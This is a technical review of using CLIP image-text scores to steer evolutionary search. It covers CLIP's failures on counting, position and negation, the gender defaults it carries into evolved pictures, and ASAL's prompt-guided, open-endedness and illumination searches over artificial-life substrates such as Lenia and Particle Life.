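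Fernando and colleagues viewed their own encoder more favourably, writing that "word order is important" to it and that it handles grammar to some extent. "Jungle in the Tiger" gave more varied pictures than "Tiger in the Jungle", which is evidence that word order affects the score, but not that it does so correctly. Fernando had the impression that the program had tried to make a tiger from a jungle and also a jungle from a tiger, as one would expect if both readings scored well. The team also evolved pictures for "a circle on a square" and "a square in a circle", but didn't report how often the shapes were arranged correctly. The later tests didn't include their encoder, so it may handle word order better than the encoders that were tested.

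### One cube or three

The prompt specifies a single cube. When Frans and colleagues asked for "a realistic painting of a sailboat", CLIPDraw filled the ocean with sailboats, and only a penalty on "many sailboats" reduced them to one. Averaging the score over cropped copies of the picture may encourage this repetition. If a picture has several cubes, most crops will contain at least one, while a single cube can fall outside the frame.

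*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) introduced CountBench, a counting test. In *CountCLIP* (2024), a small CLIP model chose the right number 27.5 per cent of the time. Kamath and colleagues used a simpler version of CountBench with 507 images of two to ten objects. For each image, the model picks from nine captions that differ only in the number, such as "3 light bulbs". CLIP models trained on LAION scored between 43.4 and 64.1 per cent, where guessing would give 11.1 per cent. They did far better than on position, but the scores may be inflated because the test images originally came from LAION. The test also starts at two objects, so it doesn't measure whether CLIP can tell one cube from several.

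*CountVideoBench* (2026) cites evidence that CLIP's answers cluster on a few common numbers, whatever the objects are. It attributes this weakness to training on image-text pairs that rarely require counting, and applies the same explanation to SigLIP.

The difficulty remains even with plain shapes. Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025), in *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, asked seven vision-language models how many shapes of a given kind an image contained. The images showed squares, circles, triangles and stars in six colours, with up to nine target shapes on a plain background. Accuracy still depended on the targets' shape, colour and position, and on the presence of other shapes. The models did best with large magenta circles, whereas a model that truly counted would do equally well with small red squares.

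### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues trace these failures to how people write captions. Someone who posts a photograph writes "at the game today!" rather than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Writing "six cats" takes more effort than "a group of cats", and readers rarely need the exact number. Writing "a cat left of a dog" instead of "a cat and a dog" puts emphasis on position. Someone who photographed the cube and the sphere would probably write "a red cube and a blue sphere", if they mentioned the colours at all.

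The team searched the captions of LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images, for words of number, position and negation, then checked samples by hand. They estimate that 1.7 per cent of captions actually count something visible, while about 0.1 per cent describe a position and 0.1 per cent a visible absence. The word "black" alone occurs in 3.2 per cent. This order matches the test results, in which the models count better than they judge positions. Colour is also easier to learn, because black shoes and a black horse share a visible property.

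If people everywhere leave out the same things, collecting more of their captions won't help much. Across 32 CLIP models of different sizes and amounts of training, more computation did not improve results on position and barely improved them on negation. It did improve counting, but the trend suggests that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered a small model's counting accuracy from 43.4 to 23.3 per cent. Asking annotators directly worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues told people to mention absences, 52 of 100 captions did so, compared with 2 of 100 under the usual instructions.

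### "No people"

Negation does more harm than the other parts of the prompt because the search can move towards the thing the person ruled out. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called NegBench, in which a model chooses the correct one of four captions for a photograph. On one collection, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption said that something was present, but only 3 per cent when it said that something was absent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so CLIP consistently favoured wrong captions. For a photograph of a dog, "This image does not include a dog" scores well because it mentions a dog. Larger versions of CLIP and SigLIP did no better.

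The problem persists in newer encoders. Kim and colleagues tested three sizes of SigLIP 2, the 2025 successor to SigLIP, on NegBench's questions about COCO photographs. The models scored between 23.9 and 27.1 per cent, and the largest scored lowest.

Kim and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Take two pictures whose embeddings differ only in the amount $\alpha$ of "people" they contain, and let $\beta$ be the weight of "people" in the text's embedding. Then

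$$s_{\text{without}} - s_{\text{with}} = -\alpha\beta .$$

The picture without people wins only if $\beta$ is negative. But a photograph captioned "no people" contains none, so its embedding has nothing in that direction. Pulling the text towards such photographs can bring $\beta$ down to zero, but it gives no push below zero. The model can learn to ignore the people but not to reject them. In the simplified model of the cube and the sphere, the three possibilities look like this:

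| Weight of "people" in the text | Correct picture | With a tree added | With a person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (counted as wanted) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0 (ignored) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| −1 (rejected) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With a weight of zero, the correct picture scores highest because any extra object weakens the match. But adding a person lowers the score no more than adding a tree, even though the prompt allows trees and forbids people.

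The argument rests on an idealised model in which each concept has its own direction and no image contains a negative amount of any concept. It also deals mainly with the half of training that pulls matching pairs together. The other half, which pushes mismatched pairs apart, could in principle make the weight negative. Kim and colleagues expect CLIP to learn a general response to words like "without" from this half, because those words recur across negated captions while any one excluded object is rare. There is some evidence for this in ConCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on negated captions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gave nearly the same embedding to "not" followed by any object.

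Retraining CLIP on more varied captions has helped somewhat. When Alhamoud and colleagues used tens of millions of synthetic captions, its accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.2 to 54.4 per cent. However, *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a generative vision-language model to judge the images each version retrieved, and reports that most retrained versions did only slightly better than the original CLIP. The exception was NegCLIP, whose training captions contrasted pairings and positions as well as negations.

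### Splitting the prompt

A programmer can avoid much of the problem by not giving CLIP the word "no" at all. The fitness function for an image $I$ then has two parts:

$$F(I) = s(I, \text{“a red cube on a blue sphere”}) - w\, s(I, \text{“people”}) .$$

CLIPDraw's negative prompts work this way, with $w = 0.3$. Frans and colleagues often saw almost no effect from them, and found no phrase like "a low-quality drawing" that improved drawings in general. A penalty can also remove things the person wanted. When they penalised "Purple" and "Red" in a drawing of a torii gate, the traditional entrance to a Japanese shrine, the gate turned green, although many real ones are red.

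Negation is hard to score partly because an image has some similarity to "people" even when nobody is in it. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) therefore compares that similarity with a reference level. A small text model first splits a caption such as "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster". The program scores the image against "a kitchen", then lowers the score if the evidence for a toaster is above the reference and raises it if the evidence is below. The adjustment is smaller when the image doesn't look much like a kitchen. If the caption only says what is absent, the score depends entirely on the evidence for that object. This method raised the score of a CLIP model trained on LAION from 24.8 to 82.4 per cent on the COCO questions, without retraining the model.

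Kim and colleagues tested a similar penalty on a harder task. For a query such as "a car is present but no traffic light", a program has to rank photographs of cars without traffic lights above photographs of cars with them. A perfect ranking scores 100. The largest SigLIP 2 model they tested scored 61.5 by itself. Removing the "traffic light" direction from the text's embedding, so that the object no longer affected the ranking, raised the score to 78.6. Adding a separate penalty for traffic lights in the image raised it to 87.1.

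Evolution is closer to this ranking task than to multiple choice, because it compares many pictures with one prompt. Pokhrel and colleagues got their best multiple-choice results by using the competing captions to set the reference level. A search with a single prompt has no competing captions, but their method also improved image ranking without them. Both teams tested existing photographs. An evolutionary search would also favour pictures containing people the penalty fails to detect, such as tiny or half-hidden figures, if the rest of the picture scored well. The colours in the first half of the prompt can still change places, because the split doesn't affect that half.

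### What the prompt leaves unsaid

A prompt never specifies everything, and the scorer's training data influence the rest. For example, most of the self-portraits that Fernando and colleagues evolved showed white men. The prompt didn't specify sex or skin colour, but some faces scored higher than others. The team also noticed that the pictures for "nurse" and "doctor" repeated the biases of pictures on the internet.

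*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* measured such defaults by making 100 pictures for each of several prompts and having a second CLIP model sort them into men and women. For "A successful student in university", it labelled 98 per cent as men. The prompts about nurses, kindergarten teachers and midwives gave only women, while firefighters, construction workers and mechanics were almost always men. People with high-paying jobs were nearly all men, but so were criminals and people with low-paying jobs. When the prompt stated the person's sex, more than 99 per cent of the pictures matched it. The second model had only two labels to choose from and may share the first model's biases, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

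The near-unanimity is probably due in part to the search. A program that drew at random from a collection of photographs of nurses would sometimes show a man. But the search maximises the score, so if pictures of women score even slightly higher for "nurse", nearly every run can end with a woman. If the word "people" makes figures appear in the picture of the cube and the sphere, the same defaults will affect who they are.

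Fernando and colleagues expect an encoder to score a rare subject, such as "black virgin and child", less reliably than a common one because it was trained on fewer examples, and they expect the evolved pictures to be worse on average. They didn't measure this. They also point out that a designer who tries several prompts and keeps the best pictures may drop the rare subject without learning that the scorer was at fault, and that no test of the encoder would detect this.

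## How does a text prompt steer the search for artificial life?

People who study artificial life often want to find events, such as a cell dividing or a flock forming. ASAL, which Kumar and colleagues released in December 2024 and published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2025, searches for such events with the CLIP score that artists had used for drawings. CLIP still scores single frames, so the search selects for how an event looks at chosen moments.

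### From parameters to a picture

Kumar and colleagues describe a simulation by three components, all of which can depend on the parameter vector $\theta$. The first is a distribution from which the program draws the initial state $s_0$. The second is a step function, which turns each state into the next, and the third is the renderer. The picture after $T$ steps is

$$RS^T(\theta) = \text{Render}_\theta\big(\text{Step}_\theta^{\,T}(s_0)\big), \qquad s_0 \sim \text{Init}_\theta ,$$

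where $\text{Step}_\theta^{\,T}$ means that the program applies the step function $T$ times. The renderer usually stays fixed. It needs parameters of its own when the numbers in a state have no obvious meaning, because the search then also has to find a way to display them.

ASAL's five substrates differ in what $\theta$ controls. In Boids, $\theta$ contains the weights of a small neural network shared by 128 objects. The objects move at a fixed speed, and the network steers each one left or right according to its 16 nearest neighbours. In Particle Life, 5,000 particles of six types attract or repel each other, and $\theta$ has only 42 entries. Of these, 36 set how strongly each type responds to every type, including its own, and the other six set the distance at which particles start to push everything away.

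In Life-like cellular automata, which are relatives of Conway's Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. That makes $2 \times 9 = 18$ cases with two possible outcomes each, so there are $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ rules. Kumar and colleagues searched these rules without a prompt, using the open-endedness score.

Lenia's cells hold values between 0 and 1. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, give the rule for its simplest version, where $X$ is the grid:

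$$X^{t+dt} = \big[X^t + dt\,\varphi(K * X^t)\big]_0^1, \qquad \varphi(x) = 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - 1 .$$

The term $K * X^t$ is a weighted average of each cell's surroundings, and the brackets keep the result between 0 and 1. A cell's value rises when this average is within about $1.2\,\sigma$ of $\mu$ and falls otherwise, so both crowded and isolated cells fade. ASAL uses a three-channel version whose $\theta$ has 45 numbers for the rule and 3,072 for a starting pattern of 32 by 32 cells. The search begins around a solution that Lenia's inventor, Bert Chan, had found.

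In a neural cellular automaton, a neural network calculates each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours, and $\theta$ consists of the network's weights. Quanta Magazine (2025) shows one that grows from a single cell into the shape of a lizard. Kumar and colleagues consider neural cellular automata the most expressive of their substrates, meaning they can produce the widest range of pictures.

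### One run

For a prompt, ASAL looks for the parameters

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\big\langle u\big(RS^T(\theta)\big),\, v(\text{prompt}_T)\big\rangle\Big] ,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are CLIP's image and text embeddings. With both scaled to length 1, the product in the angle brackets is the CLIP score. The average covers the moments $T$ for which the person has written a prompt. In the simplest case there is one prompt and one moment, the end of the run.

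One of the Lenia prompts that Sakana AI lists is "a self-replicating pattern". To search for it, the algorithm proposes 16 parameter vectors. The program runs a simulation with each vector for 256 steps and renders the final state as an image, which is 224 by 224 pixels in the code that Kumar released. It then embeds each image and scores how well it matches the prompt. The algorithm uses the 16 scores to choose where to sample next. After 10,000 rounds, the program has run 160,000 simulations.

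The algorithm is Sep-CMA-ES, a variant of CMA-ES that takes less computation. Ordinary CMA-ES learns how every pair of parameters should vary together, which requires about 4.9 million numbers for Lenia's 3,117 parameters. Sep-CMA-ES learns only how widely to vary each parameter by itself.

Each evaluation uses a single random starting state, so a candidate may owe its high score to a lucky start. In Lenia, almost 99 per cent of the parameters describe the starting pattern rather than the rule, so some of the likeness to the prompt could come from that pattern.

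Kumar and colleagues used single prompts to search Lenia, Boids and Particle Life, and judged that the search worked well "from a qualitative perspective". Sakana AI's example prompts include "a Fibonacci spiral in nature" and "collective intelligence" for Boids, and "cell division" and "a diverse ecosystem of cells" for Particle Life.

A simulation's final frame is a fair test for a shape such as a spiral, but it can't show whether a process such as cell division took place. The same frame of two touching blobs could come from one cell splitting, two cells merging or a pair that never moves, and all three would get the same score.

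Scoring more frames against the same sentence would not be enough. If the program averages the scores, the order of the frames makes no difference, so a film of a cell dividing gets the same score as the film played backwards. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (2025) tested four versions of CLIP on recognising actions and characters in simulated video. Using eight frames instead of one improved the results only marginally, and larger versions of CLIP were not consistently better. Kumar and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with models that process video directly.

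### A list of prompts

ASAL can make the score depend partly on the order of events by applying different prompts at different times. Kumar and colleagues tried this in neural cellular automata, with a list of prompts at evenly spaced moments of the run. Because every step is a neural network, they could use gradients of the score to adjust the weights and didn't need an evolution strategy. The program keeps a pool of 256 simulation states. For a million iterations, it takes eight of them, runs them 16 steps at a time and adjusts the weights to raise the score.

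The simplest list has two entries, "one cell" and "two cells". The two texts are so alike that a picture which fits one will fit the other fairly well. Take these invented scores:

| Frame | "one cell" | "two cells" |
|---|---|---|
| One blob | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Two blobs | 0.28 | 0.31 |

A simulation that goes from one blob to two averages $(0.30 + 0.31)/2 = 0.305$. One that shows two blobs throughout averages 0.295, and one that shows a single blob throughout averages 0.29. The right sequence scores highest, but only by 0.01, and only if CLIP can distinguish one blob from two. Kamath and colleagues' counting test did not measure whether it can.

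An optional term in ASAL widens the difference. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* explains that this term ties each prompt to its own part of the run by using a softmax to convert similarities into probabilities, as in CLIP's training. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability that the second frame belongs to "two cells" rather than "one cell" is 95 per cent if it shows two blobs and 12 per cent if it still shows one.

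### Has anything replicated?

Kumar and colleagues searched with the prompts "one cell" and "two cells" and conclude that the resulting rule "inherently enables self-replication". Their evidence is a sequence of frames that fits the two prompts, and a second run in which the same rule produces the sequence from a different initial state. The second run shows that the rule does not depend on one particular start.

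But a pattern that replicates makes copies that can also replicate, and neither prompt describes that. The score is highest when there are two cells at the end, so a rule that went on to make four would not score higher. Processes other than replication would also produce the two pictures. The second cell might grow out of the background, independently of the first, or the rule might turn whatever is on the grid into two cells.

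Neural cellular automata can produce their target pattern regardless of the input. In *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata*, Sinapayen trained one to grow a fish from an egg and found that it turned every input into fish, including noise and unrelated images.

Sinapayen also trained a neural cellular automaton to turn one picture of a bacterium into two, expecting that the two would then become four. Replication stopped after the first division because the copies differed slightly from the original, and the automaton had learned to divide only the exact original. Sinapayen fixed this by replacing half of the starting states in each round of training with the automaton's own output, so that it also learned to divide imperfect copies.

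To check the result, Sinapayen cut out one of the two bacteria, moved it to an empty grid and let it divide again. In a more elaborate version, a fish lays an egg that grows into the next fish, and Sinapayen followed one line of descent for 100 generations. The fish in generation 98 had lost one of its three stripes, the fish in generation 99 had all three again, and the fish in generation 100 had four. A line of descent is much stronger evidence of replication than a pair of frames, since each generation had to grow from the one before. Someone could run the same test on ASAL's two-cell rule, and could also erase the first cell before it divides to see whether two cells appear anyway.

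Another way to be sure of replication is to build it into the rules. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), every cell has its own neural network, and at each update a cell may, with a set probability, replace its network with a mutated copy of a living neighbour's. Copying then happens by definition, whatever the picture looks like, but the experiment can't show copying arising from rules that don't specify it. ASAL's result would be interesting, if it held up, because it would show this. The published evidence shows that the search found a rule that produces the two pictures in the right order, but not whether the first cell makes the second.

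### Measuring with a caterpillar

Researchers can also use the prompt score to study a simulation. Kumar and colleagues measured how well Particle Life matched "a caterpillar" with different numbers of particles, and found caterpillars only when there were at least 1,000. They connect this with the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different", the idea that large collections of simple parts behave in ways that small ones do not.

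The measurement does not exclude a more mundane explanation, that the smaller simulations have too few dots to make a recognisable picture. With 200 particles, the same forces might still arrange the dots in the same long, segmented shape, but CLIP might give it a low score because the drawing is so sparse. Rendering the smaller simulations with larger dots would help to show whether the particles behave differently or the shape is just harder to recognise.

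They then asked which of a caterpillar simulation's parameters mattered most. They varied one parameter at a time across its range, kept the others fixed, and recorded how much the score $F$ spread:

$$I_k = \operatorname{sd}_x\big[F(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{k-1},\,x,\,\theta_{k+1},\dots,\theta_n)\big] .$$

The parameter with the largest $I_k$ was the strength of the interaction between green and yellow particles, which according to Kumar and colleagues is critical for forming the caterpillar. This result is useful because it points to a cause inside the simulation that researchers can examine. But changing one parameter at a time can hide important ones. If either of two forces could hold the body together, removing one would barely lower the score, so both would look unimportant. The ranking also describes only one simulation and one prompt. A parameter that changes how the caterpillar moves,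 but not how it looks in the scored frame, would rank near the bottom.

### Too much freedom or too little

Kumar and colleagues point out that the most expressive substrate would have the colour of every pixel in a video as its parameters, or 38.5 million numbers for 256 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. Such a substrate could satisfy any prompt, but it would be useless for studying emergence because nothing in it arises from simple parts following rules. The researchers prefer substrates that build in as little information as possible and still produce a great deal. They compare these to the periodic table, a short list of elements that make up everything around us.

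A match therefore means more in some substrates than in others. If 42 numbers are enough to make thousands of particles gather into a caterpillar, the shape must come largely from the particles' interactions. A neural cellular automaton is closer to the video. *Self-Organising Textures* uses one as a "differentiable image parameterization", a renderer through which gradients can shape a picture. When a million gradient steps through such a system yield two cells, the result comes partly from the training. The match is still meaningful, because the automaton follows a local rule and a list of pixels doesn't.

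A restricted substrate may be unable to produce what the prompt describes. Morel, Moulin-Frier and Barla (2025), in *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, note that a system may not be able to produce some of the patterns a person hopes for, and that people often change their minds as they see what it can do. Their program lets users set a measurable constraint, such as the share of the image that a pattern fills, and change it during the search. They class ASAL as non-interactive because it doesn't allow a quick change of direction.

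Kumar and colleagues hoped that searching by prompt would help researchers test whether a given course of evolution is possible in a substrate. A success can show that it is, if the frames match the prompt. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the substrate or the search. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their failures often came from a lack of expressivity in the substrate. That may be right for their runs of 10,000 rounds, but the two causes are easy to confuse. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, which used Lenia, 2,000 rounds for "a caterpillar" gave a poor likeness and 4,000 a much better one, so anyone who had stopped at 2,000 might have concluded that Lenia couldn't produce one.

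One limit of Lenia is that it favours round patterns, because a cell's response depends on its neighbours' distance, not their direction. Its patterns can also die out. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* reports that some vanished during the run and never came back. A variant called Flow-Lenia prevents this by keeping the total amount of matter constant, but it is less expressive, and the team's first experiments with it produced nothing interesting.

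### Pictures, ratings and tests of behaviour

Apart from the measurements with the caterpillar, the evidence that prompts can steer the search is mostly pictures and videos that the researchers selected, along with curves of the score during the search. The pictures and videos show that a prompt can lead to a recognisable result, but not how often it does. A rising curve shows only that the algorithm can raise the score. Sakana AI itself wrote that more progress was needed before text alone could find "truly fascinating worlds".

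Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback*, use CMA-ES to evolve a swarm of particles towards a higher CLIP score, adjusting parameters such as the particles' top speed and how strongly they gather or keep apart. A small language model, trained on 100 prompts paired with suitable parameters, chooses the starting point. Ten participants compared the system's results for "Jellyfish", "Galaxy" and "Eye" with results from manual tuning. They preferred the evolved version for all three prompts and gave it higher ratings. The evolved versions also had higher CLIP scores, but the ratings are better evidence because the search was maximising the CLIP score.

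The study is small, and all three prompts name things with a characteristic shape. Li and colleagues also evolved a swarm for "Three dividing cells", but nobody rated whether the cells divided. The researchers show this swarm only as an example, and the images come from successive rounds of the search, not successive moments of one simulation.

A program can check for some behaviours directly. Cvjetko and colleagues trained an agent to nudge Lenia by adding or removing a little matter, and tested whether it left behind a soliton, a compact pattern that sustains itself. They let each world run for another 5,000 steps without interference, then checked that some matter remained and that it came to less than 10 per cent of the grid's capacity. They looked through many of the worlds that passed and found no mistakes. Because the test is automatic, they could apply it to more than 200,000 runs.

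The same test would show which of ASAL's Lenia patterns survive long after the frame that CLIP scored. It could not distinguish a caterpillar from any other compact blob, so it would have to supplement the prompt score. It also would not detect division, since Cvjetko and colleagues found that several separate solitons on one grid can pass the test as easily as a single soliton.

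## How can embeddings rank simulations without a prompt?

A person searching with a prompt can find only what they have thought to ask for, and some forms of artificial life may not have names yet. ASAL therefore includes two searches that use no text. One compares each frame of a simulation with earlier frames, and the other compares simulations with each other. Both compare images only with images, so the modality gap does not lower their scores.

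### Comparing a world with its own past

Researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing interesting new things forever, as life on Earth seems to do. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that open-endedness is subjective and hard to define. They measure novelty instead, and use CLIP's embeddings as a substitute for a human observer's sense of what looks alike. The search looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\max_{T'<T}\big\langle u\big(RS^T(\theta)\big),\, u\big(RS^{T'}(\theta)\big)\big\rangle\Big] .$$

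For each moment $T$, the program finds the earlier frame most similar to the current one and records that similarity. It then averages the similarities over the run, and the search minimizes this average. A frame counts as new only if it is unlike every earlier frame, not just the one before it. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* subtracts the similarity from 1, so a higher open-endedness score means more novelty. The examples below do the same.

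Suppose a simulation has three frames whose embeddings lie in one plane, at 0, 30 and 50 degrees. The first frame has no earlier frame to compare with. The second is 30 degrees from the first, a similarity of 0.866. The third is 50 degrees from the first but only 20 from the second, so its similarity to the nearest earlier frame is 0.940. The mean of the two similarities is 0.903, so the score is 1 − 0.903 = 0.097.

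Longer runs show which kinds of change the formula favours. With 32 frames there are 31 comparisons:

| World | What happens in embedding space | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Every frame is the same | 0 |
| Repeating cycle | The three frames above, over and over | 0.006 |
| Slow change of colour | Each frame is 5 degrees from the nearest earlier one | 0.004 |
| Faster change of colour | Each frame is 10 degrees from the nearest earlier one | 0.015 |

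The cycle gains all its novelty in its first pass, because every later frame exactly matches an earlier one. A world whose shapes stay still while its colour drifts can keep gaining novelty until it returns to a colour it has already had. If the colour drifts by 10 degrees per frame, this world scores higher than the cycle.

The score is also higher for a world that changes abruptly than for one that changes gradually, even if both end up equally far from where they began. For small angles, $1-\cos\theta$ is about $\theta^2/2$, so doubling the angle roughly quadruples its contribution. A jump of 30 degrees between two frames adds 0.134 to the sum, whereas the same 30 degrees in six equal steps adds only 0.023.

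Kumar and colleagues also tried measuring how widely the frames spread around their average, but in early experiments, comparing each frame with the most similar earlier frame worked better. One likely reason is that a simulation that flips forever between two very different pictures would have widely spread frames but show nothing new after the first flip.

### Every Life-like rule

Kumar and colleagues used this score to rank all 262,144 Life-like cellular automata. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) describes each rule as a lookup table with 18 rows. In the Game of Life, only three rows give a live cell: an empty cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with two or three stays alive. If all 18 rows gave an empty cell, the grid would go blank after one step and the score would be close to zero.

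There were few enough rules that the team could try them all instead of using an evolutionary algorithm. Each rule ran on a grid of 64 by 64 cells for 2,048 steps, from 256 random starting states in which between 5 and 40 per cent of the cells were on. The program scored 32 frames from each run, or about 2.1 billion frames from 67 million runs in total. Averaging over 256 starts makes the ranking depend much less on luck than the results of the prompt search, which used a single start for each candidate. An exhaustive search also can't miss the best rule, so the top of the list contains the highest-scoring rules of all, not just the best ones an algorithm happened to find.

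Conway's Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues describe the highest-scoring rules as being at the "edge of chaos", because their patterns neither settle down nor explode across the grid. When they mapped all the rules by the CLIP embedding of the final frame, the most open-ended ones formed a small cluster away from the main group. So the highest-scoring rules, at least, tend to end in similar-looking pictures.

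The Game of Life's rank is encouraging but only one data point, and a rule picked at random would have a one in twenty chance of doing as well. The top five per cent contains 13,107 rules, so thousands may score higher than the Game of Life. Sakana AI writes that ASAL found rules "more open-ended" than the Game of Life, meaning that they score higher on this measure. A person might not find them more interesting to watch.

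The sampling can also make a repetitive world look as if it keeps producing new patterns. If the 32 frames are evenly spaced, they are 64 steps apart. A pattern that repeats every two steps, such as the Game of Life's "blinker", would then look frozen. But a world that repeats every 101 steps would go through its cycle 20 times without the program sampling the same state twice. Its score would depend on how different those 32 states look, and the repetition would not lower it.

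The team also ran the search with raw pixels in place of CLIP's embeddings, then traced both winning rules' paths through CLIP's embedding space. The path of the rule chosen by pixels converged, while the path of the rule chosen by CLIP spread out more than the Game of Life's. This comparison favours CLIP, because the search had selected the second rule for spreading out in that space. There is still good reason to distrust pixels. If half the cells are on at random, two frames of static have a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 as lists of pixels. A world of pure static would therefore get a pixel score near 0.5, although every frame looks the same to a person.

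### Worlds that settle down

Kumar and colleagues did not run this search in Lenia, Boids or neural cellular automata. Preliminary experiments suggested that novelty is hard to sustain in Lenia and Boids. They left out neural cellular automata because they suspected, but did not test, that these can produce so much that a simulation might score highly without meaningful structure. They call extending the search a promising direction for later work.

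With these exclusions, the published ranking covers the simplest of ASAL's substrates, whose cells have two states and no gradually changing colours. Sakana AI later applied the score to Particle Life++, a version of Particle Life in which particles change colour as they interact, and their colours determine how they affect each other. It reports that ASAL found open-ended simulations there without any adjustment, and shows videos of them. A change of colour can alter the forces between these particles, so it may be part of a real change in behaviour. It also changes the picture directly, and the score combines the two effects.

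The same embeddings can show when a simulation has stopped developing. For a Lenia world, Kumar and colleagues measured how fast the embedding moves:

$$v(T) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial}{\partial T}\, u\big(RS^T(\theta)\big)\right\rVert .$$

A program can measure how fast a simulation is changing by taking the distance between the embeddings of neighbouring frames. This speed levelled off exactly when the simulation appeared to become static, so the team proposes using it as a signal to end a run. Stopping then would save a lot of computation in a search that runs hundreds of thousands of simulations.

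A world that cycles through the three frames of the earlier example keeps moving in embedding space, so its speed never falls to zero, but its later frames add nothing to its open-endedness score. A program that waited for the speed to drop would run such a world forever. The program could also stop too early, because two slow patterns on a collision course may hardly change the embedding until they meet, and then change it sharply. Kumar and colleagues show the plateau in one simulation, which illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often stopping at a plateau would end a run at the wrong time.

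### A collection of unlike worlds

Instead of one world that keeps changing, a researcher may want a broad view of what a substrate can produce. Kumar and colleagues call this search illumination. It looks for a whole set of simulations that are as far from each other as possible:

$$\{\theta_0^*,\dots,\theta_n^*\} = \arg\min_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_n}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta,T}\Big[\max_{\theta'\neq\theta}\big\langle u\big(RS^T(\theta)\big),\, u\big(RS^T(\theta')\big)\big\rangle\Big] .$$

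The formula has the same structure as the one for open-endedness, but uses the other simulations instead of the earlier frames. It scores each simulation by its similarity to its nearest neighbour in the set, so a near-duplicate of one simulation scores poorly even if it differs greatly from all the others.

A genetic algorithm carries out the search. It starts with 8,192 parameter vectors, all zeros. In Lenia, where zero stands for Chan's solution, the population presumably starts as copies of that pattern. In each round, the algorithm picks 32 members and makes a child from each by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the parent's parameters. It then removes the least novel member, one at a time, until 8,192 are left. Over 100,000 rounds, it produces 3.2 million children.

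The least novel member is the one with the smallest average distance to its two nearest neighbours. Using two neighbours breaks a tie that would arise with one. Suppose four simulations lie at 0, 10, 11 and 14 degrees. Those at 10 and 11 are each other's nearest neighbours, 1 degree apart, so a rule based on one neighbour couldn't choose between them. With two neighbours, the average distance is 2.5 degrees for the simulation at 10 and 2 degrees for the one at 11, so the algorithm removes the one at 11.

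No step checks whether a simulation is lifelike or even interesting. A dull or broken world can survive if it looks unlike the others. The expectation that the survivors will be worth looking at depends on CLIP giving similar embeddings to worlds that differ only in trivial ways.

Kumar and colleagues display the results in a "simulation atlas". They embed each simulation's final frame with CLIP, then use a method called UMAP to flatten the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map. They divide the map into tiles and show the nearest simulation within each one, leaving tiles without a simulation empty. The Lenia atlas contains many patterns that resemble cells and bacteria, arranged by colour and shape, and the researchers report that many of these had not been seen before. The Boids atlas includes the familiar flocks, along with groups that snake, circle or clump together. They also made an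 atlas of Particle Life.

The atlas is more varied than the random samples that Kumar and colleagues print beside it, and it gives a newcomer a quick idea of what each substrate can do. Its layout is less reliable. The team found that UMAP distorted the paths of simulations over time and created structure that was not in the data, so they plotted those paths along two directions of CLIP's space instead. UMAP may similarly distort the distances between tiles in the atlas. The atlas also places each simulation by its final frame alone, ignoring the frames before it.

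### CLIP, DINOv2 and raw pixels

To see how much the encoder matters, Kumar and colleagues repeated the illumination of Lenia and Boids, replacing CLIP with either DINOv2, a network that learns from images without any text, or the raw pixels. They judged the collections by eye. CLIP's seemed slightly more varied than DINOv2's in ways that people would notice, and both looked clearly better than the one based on pixels.

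The result suggests that this kind of search needs an encoder trained on many natural images, but not necessarily one trained on language. DINOv2, which cannot score prompts, did nearly as well as CLIP. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice between such models seems to matter little, but they tried only two and did not have independent judges rate the collections blind to the encoder. The small gap between CLIP and DINOv2 could easily depend on the viewer, though the large gap between either of them and pixels is easier to trust.

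Pixels do badly because a pixel measure can treat a short movement as a bigger change than a disappearance. Imagine a white square of 10 by 10 pixels on a black background. If the square disappears, 100 pixels change, but if it moves sideways by its own width, 200 pixels change. A search for variety would then fill its collection with the same pattern in different places. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) make the same point about objects that move across the frame in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*. They therefore use an image encoder to compare the outcomes of simulations, but warn that cellular automata and sparse particle systems may look unlike anything in the encoder's training images. The distances may then be noisy or reflect visual details that have little to do with the dynamics.

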